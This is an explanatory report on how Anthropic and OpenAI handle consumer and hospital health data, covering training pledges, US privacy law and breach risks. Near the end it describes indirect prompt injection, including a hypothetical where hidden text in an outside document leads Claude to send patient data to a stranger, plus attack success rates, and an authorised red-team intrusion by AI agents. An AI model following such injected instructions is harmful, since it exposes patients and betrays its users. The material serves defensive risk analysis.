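Anthropic's help page on consumer training is more specific than the pledge. The data Anthropic may train on includes the entire conversation "along with any content", but not "raw content from connectors", although connector data may be included "if it's directly copied into your conversation with Claude".

Anthropic didn't write this rule for health records. The same wording was on the page in autumn 2025, before the health connectors launched, and was still there in August 2026. Its example is Google Drive. A patient's lab results from HealthEx therefore get the same protection as a spreadsheet from her Google Drive, plus any protection the January pledge adds.

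The general privacy policy is broader. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says that data Claude retrieves from a connected service "becomes part of your Inputs", and that Anthropic may train on users' inputs and outputs unless they opt out. Together, these terms would allow Anthropic to train on a patient's records from HealthEx unless the patient has opted out. The policy has no exception for health data or for raw content from connectors.

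PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* drew attention to the new wording about inputs. The January version already counted material from connected apps as user inputs, though in vaguer language, so the problem was not entirely new. Anthropic has since changed the policy's date to 10 September 2026, in an update that mainly concerned users in South Korea, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

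The privacy policy and the help page don't strictly contradict each other, because the policy sets out what Anthropic may do, and a company can promise to do less than its terms allow. Most plausibly, Anthropic reserves a broad right in the policy but doesn't use it for raw connector content. But a user who reads only the policy would conclude that her connected records can be used for training, the opposite of what she would conclude from the announcement alone.

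When Anthropic summarised the July changes, it repeated three commitments: it doesn't sell users' data, it keeps Claude free of advertising, and it lets users control whether their conversations improve its models. It did not repeat the pledge not to train on health data. The January announcement still includes that pledge, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic has withdrawn it. But a reader of the summary would think that protection from training depends on the user's privacy setting.

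NiaHealth, which built its own health connector, does not rely on the pledge and warns its customers that Claude or ChatGPT may train on the information they share, depending on their plan and settings. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic does, because NiaHealth wrote it for both chatbots and says it can't see how either one handles the data. It may just be a precaution. Still, Anthropic made the pledge alongside four integrations and hasn't said whether it also covers connectors that other health companies have added since.

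### The consumer health data policy

Users in Washington and in states with similar laws are also covered by a consumer health data policy that Anthropic added on 12 January 2026. "Consumer health data" is those laws' term for health information about individuals that HIPAA does not protect. Where the policy applies, it overrides the general privacy policy if the two conflict.

Anthropic defines consumer health data broadly, to include diagnoses, symptoms, test results, medication, genetic data and anything else from which someone could infer a person's health. The policy covers such data when a user provides it directly, "including" by connecting an app, so it should also cover a test result that she types or uploads. However, Anthropic's summary describes the policy as applying to users "who choose to integrate third-party health applications with Claude". Under that description, a Washington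 resident who only types her symptoms would not be covered. The policy's text should carry more weight than the summary.

Anthropic doesn't list training among its purposes for using this data. The closest purpose it lists is to "develop, test and improve our services", which it limits to data "in an aggregated form".

Aggregated data normally means totals or averages for many people, such as the share of users who ask about cholesterol. De-identified data can still describe one person, such as a woman's complete test results without her name. The general privacy policy lets Anthropic train models on either kind. The health policy mentions only aggregated data, so it appears to rule out using one person's record to improve Claude, even with the name removed. But it doesn't define "aggregated" or rule out training a model on aggregated figures. Such training would pose little risk to any individual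 if the groups were large enough.

A user in Washington therefore has a good argument that Anthropic can't train on the cholesterol result she typed, even with her training setting on. Anthropic could reply that the health policy doesn't expressly ban training and refers readers to the general policy for more on how Anthropic uses data. It could also argue that she consented through the setting, since the health policy says Anthropic may seek consent for certain uses. The user's argument seems stronger, because Anthropic introduces its list as the purposes for which it uses health data, and the training setting is a general one for improving Claude, with no mention of health.

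### One cholesterol result in four forms

The patient with the cholesterol test can share the same result with Claude in several ways. This example assumes that her training setting is on, her state has no consumer health data law, she hasn't rated any answers, and Anthropic's systems haven't flagged her chats.

| Form of the result | Does the January pledge cover it? | What do the general terms allow? |
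|---|---|---|
| Record that Claude retrieves through HealthEx | Yes | The privacy policy allows training, but the help page excludes raw connector content |
| PDF that she uploads | Unclear | Training |
| Figure that she types | Unclear | Training |
| Figure that Claude repeats in its answer | Probably, but Anthropic doesn't address it | Training, unless the exclusion for connectors extends to answers |

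She has the best protection when Claude fetches the result from her record through HealthEx. The result is then clearly raw connector content. Both the pledge and the help page indicate that Anthropic won't train on it, despite the broader wording of the privacy policy.

If she instead downloads the lab report from the hospital's website and uploads it as a PDF, Anthropic's rule for connectors doesn't cover it. The privacy policy explicitly counts uploaded content as user input. The file probably contains more than the one figure, including her name, her date of birth and other results from the same blood sample. Anthropic's filter may remove some of these details before training, but she can't check whether it has.

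If she had let Claude open the same PDF through the Google Drive connector, Anthropic would have treated it as raw connector content and excluded it from training. Few people would guess that attaching a file directly gives it less protection.

Typing "my LDL cholesterol is 118" reveals less about her than the report does, but Anthropic may also train on that sentence. The same applies if she copies the figure from HealthEx's website and pastes it into the chat, which is the most obvious meaning of "directly copied into your conversation". Only Neowin's broad reading of the pledge would keep a typed or pasted figure out of training.

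The promise is hardest to apply to Claude's own answers. Suppose Claude retrieves two results through HealthEx and tells a user that her LDL cholesterol has fallen from 161 to 118 since she began taking a statin. The sentence contains her test results and her medication, but it is no longer raw content from a connector. Under the privacy policy, it is an output, and Anthropic may train on outputs. The help page is unclear on this point, because "directly copied" could cover only data that a user pastes in, or also records that Claude quotes.

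Even on the narrow reading, the pledge should cover this answer, because the figures are her health data and came through one of the integrations Anthropic was describing. People connect their records to get such answers, so a promise that protected the original record but not Claude's repetition of it would be of little use. Help Net Security raised a related concern in January, listing the downstream use of generated material among its questions about the integrations.

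Anthropic could keep the promise in full by excluding every conversation in which Claude used a health connector from training. It may already do this, but its published terms don't say so. If it removes only the connector's raw response, the rest of the chat remains available for training, including the patient's follow-up questions. A question such as "Could the statin be why my legs ache?" would still reveal a medicine and a symptom.

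### How a user can avoid the uncertainty

The patient can avoid most of these distinctions by turning off training in her privacy settings. Anthropic then won't use her previous or new chats for future training, whether her result came from HealthEx, a PDF or her own typing, and whether or not Claude repeated it. She would also need to avoid rating answers about her health. She can't opt out of the exception for chats that Anthropic's safety systems flag.

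If the training setting was on when a user discussed her results, turning it off later doesn't remove those chats from models that Anthropic has already trained, so it is better to check the setting before connecting any records.

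## What could hold Anthropic to its promises to consumers?

US consumer protection law gives government agencies some power over a company that breaks its promises about health data, even where HIPAA doesn't apply. Residents of Washington State have the strongest protection because they can sue. Elsewhere, much depends on whether an agency discovers the broken promise and decides to act. Anthropic can also change its terms for data that people share in the future, as OpenAI did in 2026.

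### The critics' argument

Several privacy lawyers and researchers have argued that people who connect medical records to a chatbot must rely mainly on the company's promises. Most were talking about OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which launched four days before Claude for Healthcare, but their reasoning applies to any chatbot company not covered by HIPAA.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Hart that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law and that most states don't have one either. People who use tools like ChatGPT Health therefore depend largely on the company's own privacy policy and terms of use for protection.

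Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that each company can set its own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data. CyberScoop presented this as a comment on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His fuller statement, in Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?*, opens with OpenAI's announcement, so Crawford was responding to OpenAI.

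A company can change the rules it sets for itself. Hannah van Kolfschooten, who researches digital health law at the University of Basel, told Hart that OpenAI may change its terms over time and that users have to trust it not to. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School agreed that companies could always change their privacy practices. In EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026), Sara Geoghegan said OpenAI was "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". All three were discussing OpenAI, but Shachar's point that a company complying with HIPAA voluntarily faces little penalty if it fails applies equally to Anthropic's consumer products.

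Geoghegan told CyberScoop, in an article that also covered Anthropic, that no general federal limit stops companies from selling data brokers health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Anthropic's statement that it doesn't sell users' data is also a promise.

In *The health AI agent rush*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared five health products that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched between January and March 2026. All five companies promised not to train on health data, but Christakis writes that each controls its own rules and none has them independently verified.

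He also thinks the promises are narrower than they sound, because a company that keeps health data out of its "foundation models" could still use it for product analytics or quality improvement. This objection applies less to Anthropic, whose January pledge covered "models" in general. It still partly applies, because Anthropic's health data policy allows the company to use aggregated data to improve its services.

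Christakis asks whether companies will keep the promises they made while trying to win users' trust once they need to make money from these products. He also points out that none of the five has encryption that would stop the company itself from reading health conversations. That matters if a court orders a company to hand over those conversations, as a court did with millions of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case.

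Companies can change their terms, as the critics say, but several laws limit how a company can break or change a promise. Van Kolfschooten therefore went too far when she told ChatGPT users "you are not protected by law".

### How OpenAI changed its promise

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space in its app for health conversations. In *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for that version, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories. One answer on the page added "by default", which left room for exceptions.

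On 23 July, OpenAI opened a redesigned version to adults across the United States. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space, so OpenAI now let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that OpenAI would not train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose".

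OpenAI's promise about conversations lasted less than four months. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, still rules out training on synced records, but it now allows OpenAI to use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from them, depending on the user's settings.

| Date in 2026 | Does OpenAI train on synced records? | Does it train on conversations that use them? |
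|---|---|---|
| 7 January | No | No |
| 23 July | No | No, whatever the user's training setting |
| 19 November | No | It may, if the user's training setting is on |

OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* still included the July promise in a version that describes a September update. OpenAI therefore changed its terms between September and 19 November, most likely on the later date.

OpenAI says it changed its terms to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". This is plausible, because conversations about real medical histories show what patients ask and where the model's answers fall short. But OpenAI was already working to improve ChatGPT's health answers in July, when it promised not to use these conversations, so the stated reason explains what the company gains from the new terms better than why it changed its mind.

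Suppose the patient with the cholesterol test asks ChatGPT whether her LDL cholesterol has fallen. ChatGPT reads her synced records and answers that it has fallen from 161 to 118. OpenAI won't train on the lab records themselves, but it may train on the conversation, which contains both figures. According to OpenAI's current help page, she can prevent this by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in her data controls.

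In July, OpenAI had told her that this setting didn't affect such conversations. If she left it on for that reason, the November terms made her new conversations available for training without her doing anything. OpenAI says only that it "may" email or otherwise notify users about material changes. It also doesn't explain in its notice whether the new terms apply to earlier conversations.

OpenAI loosened another control in the same period. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records in an answer. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", so ChatGPT can apparently now read the records without asking each time.

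Van Kolfschooten's warning about OpenAI therefore proved correct within a year. Anthropic has not made a similar change, and its January pledge remains in effect. It changed its general consumer terms in 2025 to allow training on chats, though users had to choose whether to allow this before they could continue. Anthropic hasn't settled whether it may train on an answer in which Claude repeats a connected record. OpenAI's new terms are clearer on this point but less protective.

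### Which laws apply

Four laws are particularly relevant if Anthropic breaks a promise to consumers or loses control of their data.

| Law | Does it reach Anthropic? | Who can sue? | Penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Yes | The FTC | Usually no fine for a first violation; up to $53,088 for each violation of an FTC order | Sets no general privacy standard |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Probably, for connected records | The federal government | Up to $53,088 per violation | Mainly concerns disclosures, not training |
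| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Yes, for Washington residents | The state attorney general and consumers | Up to $7,500 per violation in state cases; damages in private ones | Most people elsewhere |
| Nevada's consumer health data law | Probably, for people in Nevada | State officials | Thousands of dollars per wilful violation | No private lawsuits; narrower definition of health data |

The two federal maximums are the FTC's 2025 figures. Because the penalties apply per violation, a case involving many users could produce a much larger total.

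### What the FTC can do about a broken promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The claim doesn't have to be in a contract either, so section 5 covers the pledge in Anthropic's launch announcement.

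If Anthropic trained on records Claude retrieved through HealthEx, the FTC would have a straightforward case. A case about symptoms a user typed would be harder, because Anthropic didn't define "health data". But under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a company is responsible if its claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, so the vagueness of the pledge could weaken Anthropic's defense.

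The FTC also limits retroactive changes to privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and later rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair.

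The FTC made a similar allegation in 2023 against 1Health.io, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. It alleged that the company had widened its rights to share data without notifying customers who had already sent in their DNA. 1Health.io settled for $75,000.

In February 2024, the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on users' data could be unfair or deceptive. On this view, Anthropic could adopt new terms for records that people connect after the change, but it would need clear consent before applying them to records it already held. The FTC developed this position mainly through settlements and guidance, so a company might challenge it in court.

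By the same standard, OpenAI may apply its November terms to new conversations if it tells users clearly. Applying them without new consent to conversations from the summer, when it had promised the opposite, would be much harder to defend.

The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to punish a first offence. It usually can't seek fines until a company has violated an order the FTC already obtained against it. In 2021, the Supreme Court also stopped the FTC from using one of its main powers to seek refunds for consumers directly in court. The FTC still has other ways to seek compensation, and companies may agree to pay in a settlement, as BetterHelp did.

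An FTC order can still be costly, because it can require a company to delete its models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about face recognition, and it had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a version of Claude would probably cost Anthropic far more than a fine. But a court might well find that disproportionate if health conversations made up a tiny part of the training text.

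A violation would also be difficult to detect. Outside researchers can sometimes observe a company sending users' information to advertising companies, as GoodRx and BetterHelp did, but training takes place inside the company. Someone would probably have to leak evidence or report the practice, or the FTC would have to use its power to demand internal documents.

Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so enforcement depends on the agency's priorities. In December 2025, the FTC withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. That case concerned fake reviews, so it is little evidence of how the agency would treat a broken health privacy promise, but it shows that the FTC's approach to AI companies can change. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws, which gives consumers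 some protection if the FTC doesn't act.

### What the breach rule adds

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers certain health records outside HIPAA. The law firm Hooper Lundy thought the rule might apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer tools.

The rule applies to companies that offer a "personal health record", an electronic record that can draw health information from several sources and mainly serves the individual. HealthEx closely fits this description because it collects a patient's records from different providers. Claude is a general chatbot, but it can combine those records with data from Apple Health. The rule also covers companies that access information in another company's personal health record, so Anthropic is probably covered when it handles connected records. A chat in which someone only types her symptoms is much less likely to be covered.

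The duties after a breach resemble HIPAA's, with the same 60-day limit for telling the people affected. The company must also notify the FTC, and must do so at the same time if the breach affects 500 people or more. If a thief copied the patient's connected lab results from Anthropic, the company would legally have to tell her, provided the rule applies and the data was not properly encrypted.

The FTC's 2024 amendments to its Health Breach Notification Rule clarify that a breach includes not only hacking but also a company's disclosure of health information without the person's authorization. GoodRx paid a penalty under this rule for not reporting such disclosures. Unlike section 5 of the FTC Act, the rule allows fines for a first violation.

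The rule does little to enforce the no-training pledge because it mainly covers someone obtaining health information without permission, and Anthropic would already hold the data lawfully. The FTC could try to argue that the rule also covers unauthorised use, but it would have a simpler case under section 5. The rule also doesn't set security standards like those in HIPAA's Security Rule.

### Washington's and Nevada's health data laws

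Washington's My Health My Data Act took effect for most companies on 31 March 2024. It covers companies of any size that offer products to people in Washington and decide how to use those people's health data. Anthropic has a separate health data policy for residents of Washington and states with similar laws, though it doesn't list the other states.

Under the act, a company needs a person's consent to collect or use her health data beyond what is necessary for the service she requested. If she asks Claude to explain a cholesterol result, Claude has to read the result, but Anthropic would need her consent to train a future model on it because the explanation doesn't require that training.

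The act also bars a company from using health data for a purpose its published policy doesn't list, unless it first discloses the new purpose and obtains consent. The list of purposes in Anthropic's policy therefore has legal force for Washington residents. Training isn't on that list, so Anthropic couldn't start training on their individual records just by changing its general terms.

Anthropic would have a weak case that a user consented by leaving the general training setting on. Under the act, accepting broad terms of use is not consent, and neither is an agreement that a company obtains through a deceptive design. The setting doesn't mention health, and it was on by default in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up. This supports the Washington user's claim that Anthropic can't train on a result she typed.

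She can also ask for a copy of her health data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted. These rights have exceptions. For example, the act lets companies process data to prevent fraud and other illegal activity, so Anthropic could probably still review many of the chats its safety systems flag.

A Washington consumer can sue a company that violates the act, but she has to show an injury to her "business or property", which could be difficult if her cholesterol result only became part of a training set. She might argue that she paid for a subscription she would not otherwise have bought. If she wins, the court can award her losses and legal costs, and can increase the damages up to a limit. A case brought by the state may be the more realistic threat, because the attorney general doesn't need to show that any particular person lost money.

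The act does not cover de-identified data. Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's account before training, but that may not be enough, because the text of the chat can still identify the user. To rely on this exception, Anthropic would have to show that nobody could reasonably link the text to the user.

Nevada's law took effect on the same day as Washington's and has similar rules on consent and deletion. It doesn't allow consumers to sue, and it covers only information that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A record that Claude reads to explain a diagnosis should be covered. But Anthropic could argue that it isn't trying to identify anyone's health status when it uses an old chat for training, so a Nevada resident has weaker protection than a Washington resident.

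Most Americans live in states without a separate law of this kind, but some of those states protect health information through a general privacy law. Since July 2024, Texas has required companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, including health diagnoses. Connecticut added rules on consumer health data to its general privacy law in 2023. In a state with neither kind of law, Anthropic's health data policy probably adds nothing, and enforcement would depend mainly on general consumer protection law.

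### What happens to the data if a company is sold

A promise about data may need to hold even after the company changes owners. Geoghegan cited the genetic testing company 23andMe to CyberScoop as an example of the risk. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held genetic data from about 15 million customers.

More than two dozen states went to court to stop 23andMe from selling the data without customers' explicit consent. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote that any buyer should have to follow the company's existing privacy promises. In June 2025 the court approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, a 23andMe co-founder. The buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

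The promises stayed in force in that case, but customers' data still moved to a new owner without each customer's consent. The promises held partly because the buyer's leader had helped found the company and because states applied pressure. Customers of a less prominent company might not get the same attention.

The same could happen to people's conversations with a chatbot. In the privacy policy that ConductAtlas recorded in April 2026, Anthropic said it would disclose users' personal data as part of a merger, a bankruptcy or another transfer of business assets. OpenAI's health notice also allows disclosure in a business transaction.

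This wording matters in bankruptcy. If a company has promised not to transfer personal data to outsiders, US bankruptcy law generally requires a privacy ombudsman and a court to review a sale that would break the promise. A company whose policy permits the transfer may avoid that step. The court could still order a review, and 23andMe accepted an ombudsman even though its policy mentioned a possible sale.

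Washington's act doesn't prevent such a transfer either. Companies normally need a person's signed authorization to sell her health data, but a transfer as part of a merger or bankruptcy is exempt if the buyer takes over the business and follows the act, as Anthropic must. Under the FTC's approach, the buyer would also need users' consent to drop Anthropic's promises about the data it acquired.

HealthEx may present a greater risk than Anthropic. It is a start-up, and it holds a broader copy of the patient's records than Claude does. If another company bought HealthEx, her hospital history could pass to the buyer even if nothing changed at Anthropic. She can reduce the risk by deleting her HealthEx account when she no longer needs it.

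### Bills that would close the gap

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. The bill would have federal regulators write privacy, security and breach rules for companies that handle health information outside HIPAA, such as the makers of health apps and wearable devices. This would address the critics' main objection, that companies decide for themselves how much protection to offer. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member would have to introduce it again.

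New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill in January 2025 that was stricter than Washington's law in some respects. It would have barred most uses of health information that were not strictly necessary for a requested service, unless the person gave a separate authorization. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December.

A recent California law, AB 489, prohibits AI systems from functioning as licensed health professionals and restricts marketing that suggests they have clinical expertise, according to Hooper Lundy. The law could affect how a company advertises a health chatbot, but it doesn't stop the company from training on users' records.

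## How can patient data be exposed even under a HIPAA agreement?

A business associate agreement (BAA) makes Anthropic answerable for the patient data it handles for a hospital, but records can still reach people who shouldn't see them. Some of these exposures violate HIPAA, such as when a nurse pastes notes into a personal account. Others are legal, because HIPAA lets hospitals and insurers share PHI for many purposes without asking the patient, and it doesn't protect properly de-identified records. Both kinds of exposure can reveal a patient's diagnosis, but the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) can penalise only the violations.

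Consumers who connect their own records to Claude face many of the same technical risks, but HIPAA's duties don't apply to Anthropic's copy of those records.

### Staff who use personal accounts or uncovered features

A doctor may paste a patient's notes into her own Claude account to write a discharge letter quickly. The hospital's BAA doesn't cover that account, even if it covers her work account, and Anthropic may train on the chat if her training setting is on. Staff can make a similar mistake in the hospital's own account by putting PHI into a feature the BAA doesn't cover, such as Agent Skills.

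Programmers may share PHI without noticing. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *What AI Coding Tools Actually Promise in a HIPAA-Compliant World*, describes a developer who pastes scheduling code that refers to a patient's Medicaid eligibility dates into an AI coding tool. He also wrote in that article, published in August, that Anthropic's HIPAA-ready offering did not include the Claude Code access bundled with its plans. By December, the offering could include that access with the HIPAA configuration. Staff who learned the rules a few months earlier can therefore easily get them wrong.

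In a Wolters Kluwer survey (2026), 40% of healthcare professionals had encountered unauthorised AI tools at work but not used them, and another 17% had used them, according to BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reported that one in ten of all respondents had used one for direct patient care.

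The survey included 256 providers and 262 administrators and was conducted online in December 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How are shadow AI tools used in healthcare?* (2026). The 17% doesn't measure how many staff violated HIPAA, since a doctor may ask an unapproved chatbot only a general question about a drug. But some respondents may not have admitted to breaking their employer's rules. Wolters Kluwer also sells AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved ones.

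Many staff don't know the rules well. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 63% of those who knew about their organisation's AI policies understood how privacy rules such as HIPAA apply to AI. Only 51% knew of a policy listing approved and unapproved tools.

A hospital generally violates the Privacy Rule if its staff give PHI to a software company without a BAA. It must then assess whether it has to report the disclosure as a breach, and deleting the chat quickly may count in its favour. HIPAA also requires the hospital to train its staff and to discipline those who break its privacy policies.

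The most practical safeguard is to give staff an approved tool that does what they need and to block personal AI accounts on the hospital's network and computers. Blocking alone has limited effect because staff have their own phones. Yaw Fellin, a senior executive at Wolters Kluwer, says staff may take risks when approved options aren't available. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is probably right, since a doctor with a good approved tool has less reason to look for another.

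### Break-ins at vendors

The largest known breach of US health data happened at Change Healthcare, Optum's claims clearinghouse. In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity (multifactor authentication). Nine days later, they locked the company's computers with ransomware. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not process claims normally for weeks.

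The criminals also copied data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. The data included diagnoses, test results and insurance details. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but a second group later threatened to publish the files.

Many of the providers and insurers that used Change had BAAs with it. The agreements helped determine who had to notify patients, but they could not make up for the missing login check. Change began sending letters to patients only in late July, about five months after the attack, partly because it took a long time to work out whose data the criminals had.

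Anthropic had a much smaller incident in October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up, used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme that allows outside researchers to look for weaknesses and report them, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

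The researchers reached business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's investigation. Anthropic said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Chowdhary's account of Cathedral's draft report doesn't mention customers' conversations, which supports Anthropic's statement.

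The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside tools, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same weaknesses. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

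If the systems Cathedral reached held no PHI, the intrusion was not a HIPAA breach. It still shows why Anthropic tells hospitals to keep PHI out of billing fields and support requests. A patient's name entered there could end up in an ordinary business system, without the protections Anthropic applies to chats. A criminal could also use stolen contact details to send a hospital's staff a convincing fake message from Anthropic.

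If a break-in reached PHI, Anthropic would have to tell the hospital, which would have to notify patients. A hospital can limit the potential damage by setting short retention periods or applying for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let it keep the stored copy in its own cloud account. Multifactor authentication on staff accounts makes stolen passwords much less useful.

### The delayed update to the Security Rule

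The Security Rule requires organisations to check the identity of anyone who uses electronic PHI, but it doesn't specify multifactor authentication. The update that HHS proposed in January 2025 would require it in most cases, which addresses the weakness at Change. According to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*, the proposal would also expand encryption requirements, demand more detailed risk analyses and strengthen oversight of business associates. At least once a year, a hospital would have to get written confirmation from each business associate that the required technical safeguards were in place.

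OCR received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal. In December 2025, an association of hospital technology executives and more than 100 health systems and other providers asked HHS to withdraw it, according to Fierce Healthcare. They objected to the cost and said the deadlines were unreasonable.

HHS has delayed the proposal but not withdrawn it. In summer 2026, it moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that such dates are projections and can change. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) says the rule may still go ahead in some form. HHS finished its separate Privacy Rule changes in November, so it has not stopped updating HIPAA altogether.

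In the proposal's explanatory text, HHS wrote that the Security Rule protects electronic PHI that a covered entity or business associate holds in AI training data or in AI systems' predictions. HHS expects organisations that use AI to include those tools in their risk analyses, considering what data each tool can access and who receives its output.

These explanations are not binding, but the duty they describe largely exists already. A hospital must analyse the risks to all its electronic PHI, including any that staff enter into Claude. HHS's older guidance on cloud computing also applies to AI services that store or process PHI.

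### Hostile instructions in documents and web pages

An AI model receives as text both its user's instructions and the documents it reads, and it can confuse the two. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions for the model into something a user will ask it to read, such as a web page, an email or an attachment. If the model follows them, it may do something the user never requested.

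Suppose an insurer connects Claude to its member records and email system. A nurse asks Claude to summarise a document from outside the company, which contains hidden instructions to send information to a stranger. Claude could disclose patient data even though the nurse did nothing wrong and nobody stole a password. This requires Claude to be able to read the patient data, read the outsider's text and send information out. The insurer can prevent the disclosure by removing any one of these abilities.

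Researchers have measured how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, covers models from several companies, including some older models. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's own February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 vary greatly with the setting.

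| Test | Conditions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models; attackers could see the whole conversation | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | 19.6% of runs as judged by an AI model; 15.4% by a simpler automatic check |
| Opus 4.6, coding | No added safeguards | None in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | No added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th |
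| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | With added safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. In the competition, the model had to both carry out a harmful action and conceal it, which made it harder for attackers to succeed. But they could see the whole conversation, which an outsider targeting a hospital normally couldn't. *INFUSE* covers several kinds of harmful action, not only disclosing data. None of these figures is an estimate of how often patient data would leak from a real hospital.

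A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once is likely to fail again in a similar situation. Attacks on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, but would almost certainly have succeeded if the attempts had been independent.

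The Opus 4.6 figures probably overstate the risk with current Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September, reports improved resistance to indirect prompt injection. Still, all 13 models in the competition were vulnerable, and their resistance depended more on the model family and training methods than on general capability, so a hospital can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

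If an attacker obtains PHI this way, the hospital has to assess the incident as a possible breach. It may have little claim against Anthropic, because the BAA doesn't cover data that Claude sends to third parties through connectors. The hospital should have considered this risk in its own analysis before turning on the connectors.

The HIPAA configuration for Claude Code and Cowork removes some of the ways patient data can get out. Claude can't control the computer's screen or fetch a page from a web address, and each ordinary connector stays off until an owner enables it. However, staff can set up certain connections on their own computers without an owner's help, unless the hospital blocks them.

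A feature can be covered by the BAA and still carry this kind of risk. For example, the BAA covers a mode of Claude Code that lets Claude act without asking for permission each time. "Covered means only that your BAA applies," Anthropic warns, and the hospital must decide whether to allow the mode. A cautious hospital would turn it off, require staff to approve anything Claude sends, and keep outside documents out of sessions that can reach patient records. The configuration also disables Anthropic's security scanning of Skills and plugins, so the hospital has to review those itself.

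### Records without names

A hospital may share properly de-identified records without a BAA, but someone could still work out whose they are. For example, if a record lists a rare injury, the patient's sex and the year of treatment, a newspaper story about the injury may be enough to identify the patient.

In a 2018 study, Ji Su Yoo, Alexandra Thaler, Latanya Sweeney and Jinyan Zang tested whether patients could be identified in hospital data from Maine and Vermont. The records had no names but included details such as patients' ages and diagnoses. The researchers collected local news stories about named people who had been in hospital, then looked for a single record that fitted each story. They matched 28.3% of the people in the Maine stories and 34% of those in the Vermont stories.

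When the team removed enough detail to meet HIPAA's identifier-removal standard, the rates fell considerably, to 3.2% in Maine and 10.6% in Vermont. These results apply to people whose hospital stays had made the news, so they don't mean that an attacker could identify a tenth of all Vermont patients. However, someone who knows a patient personally, such as a former spouse or an employer, may have similar clues without news coverage.

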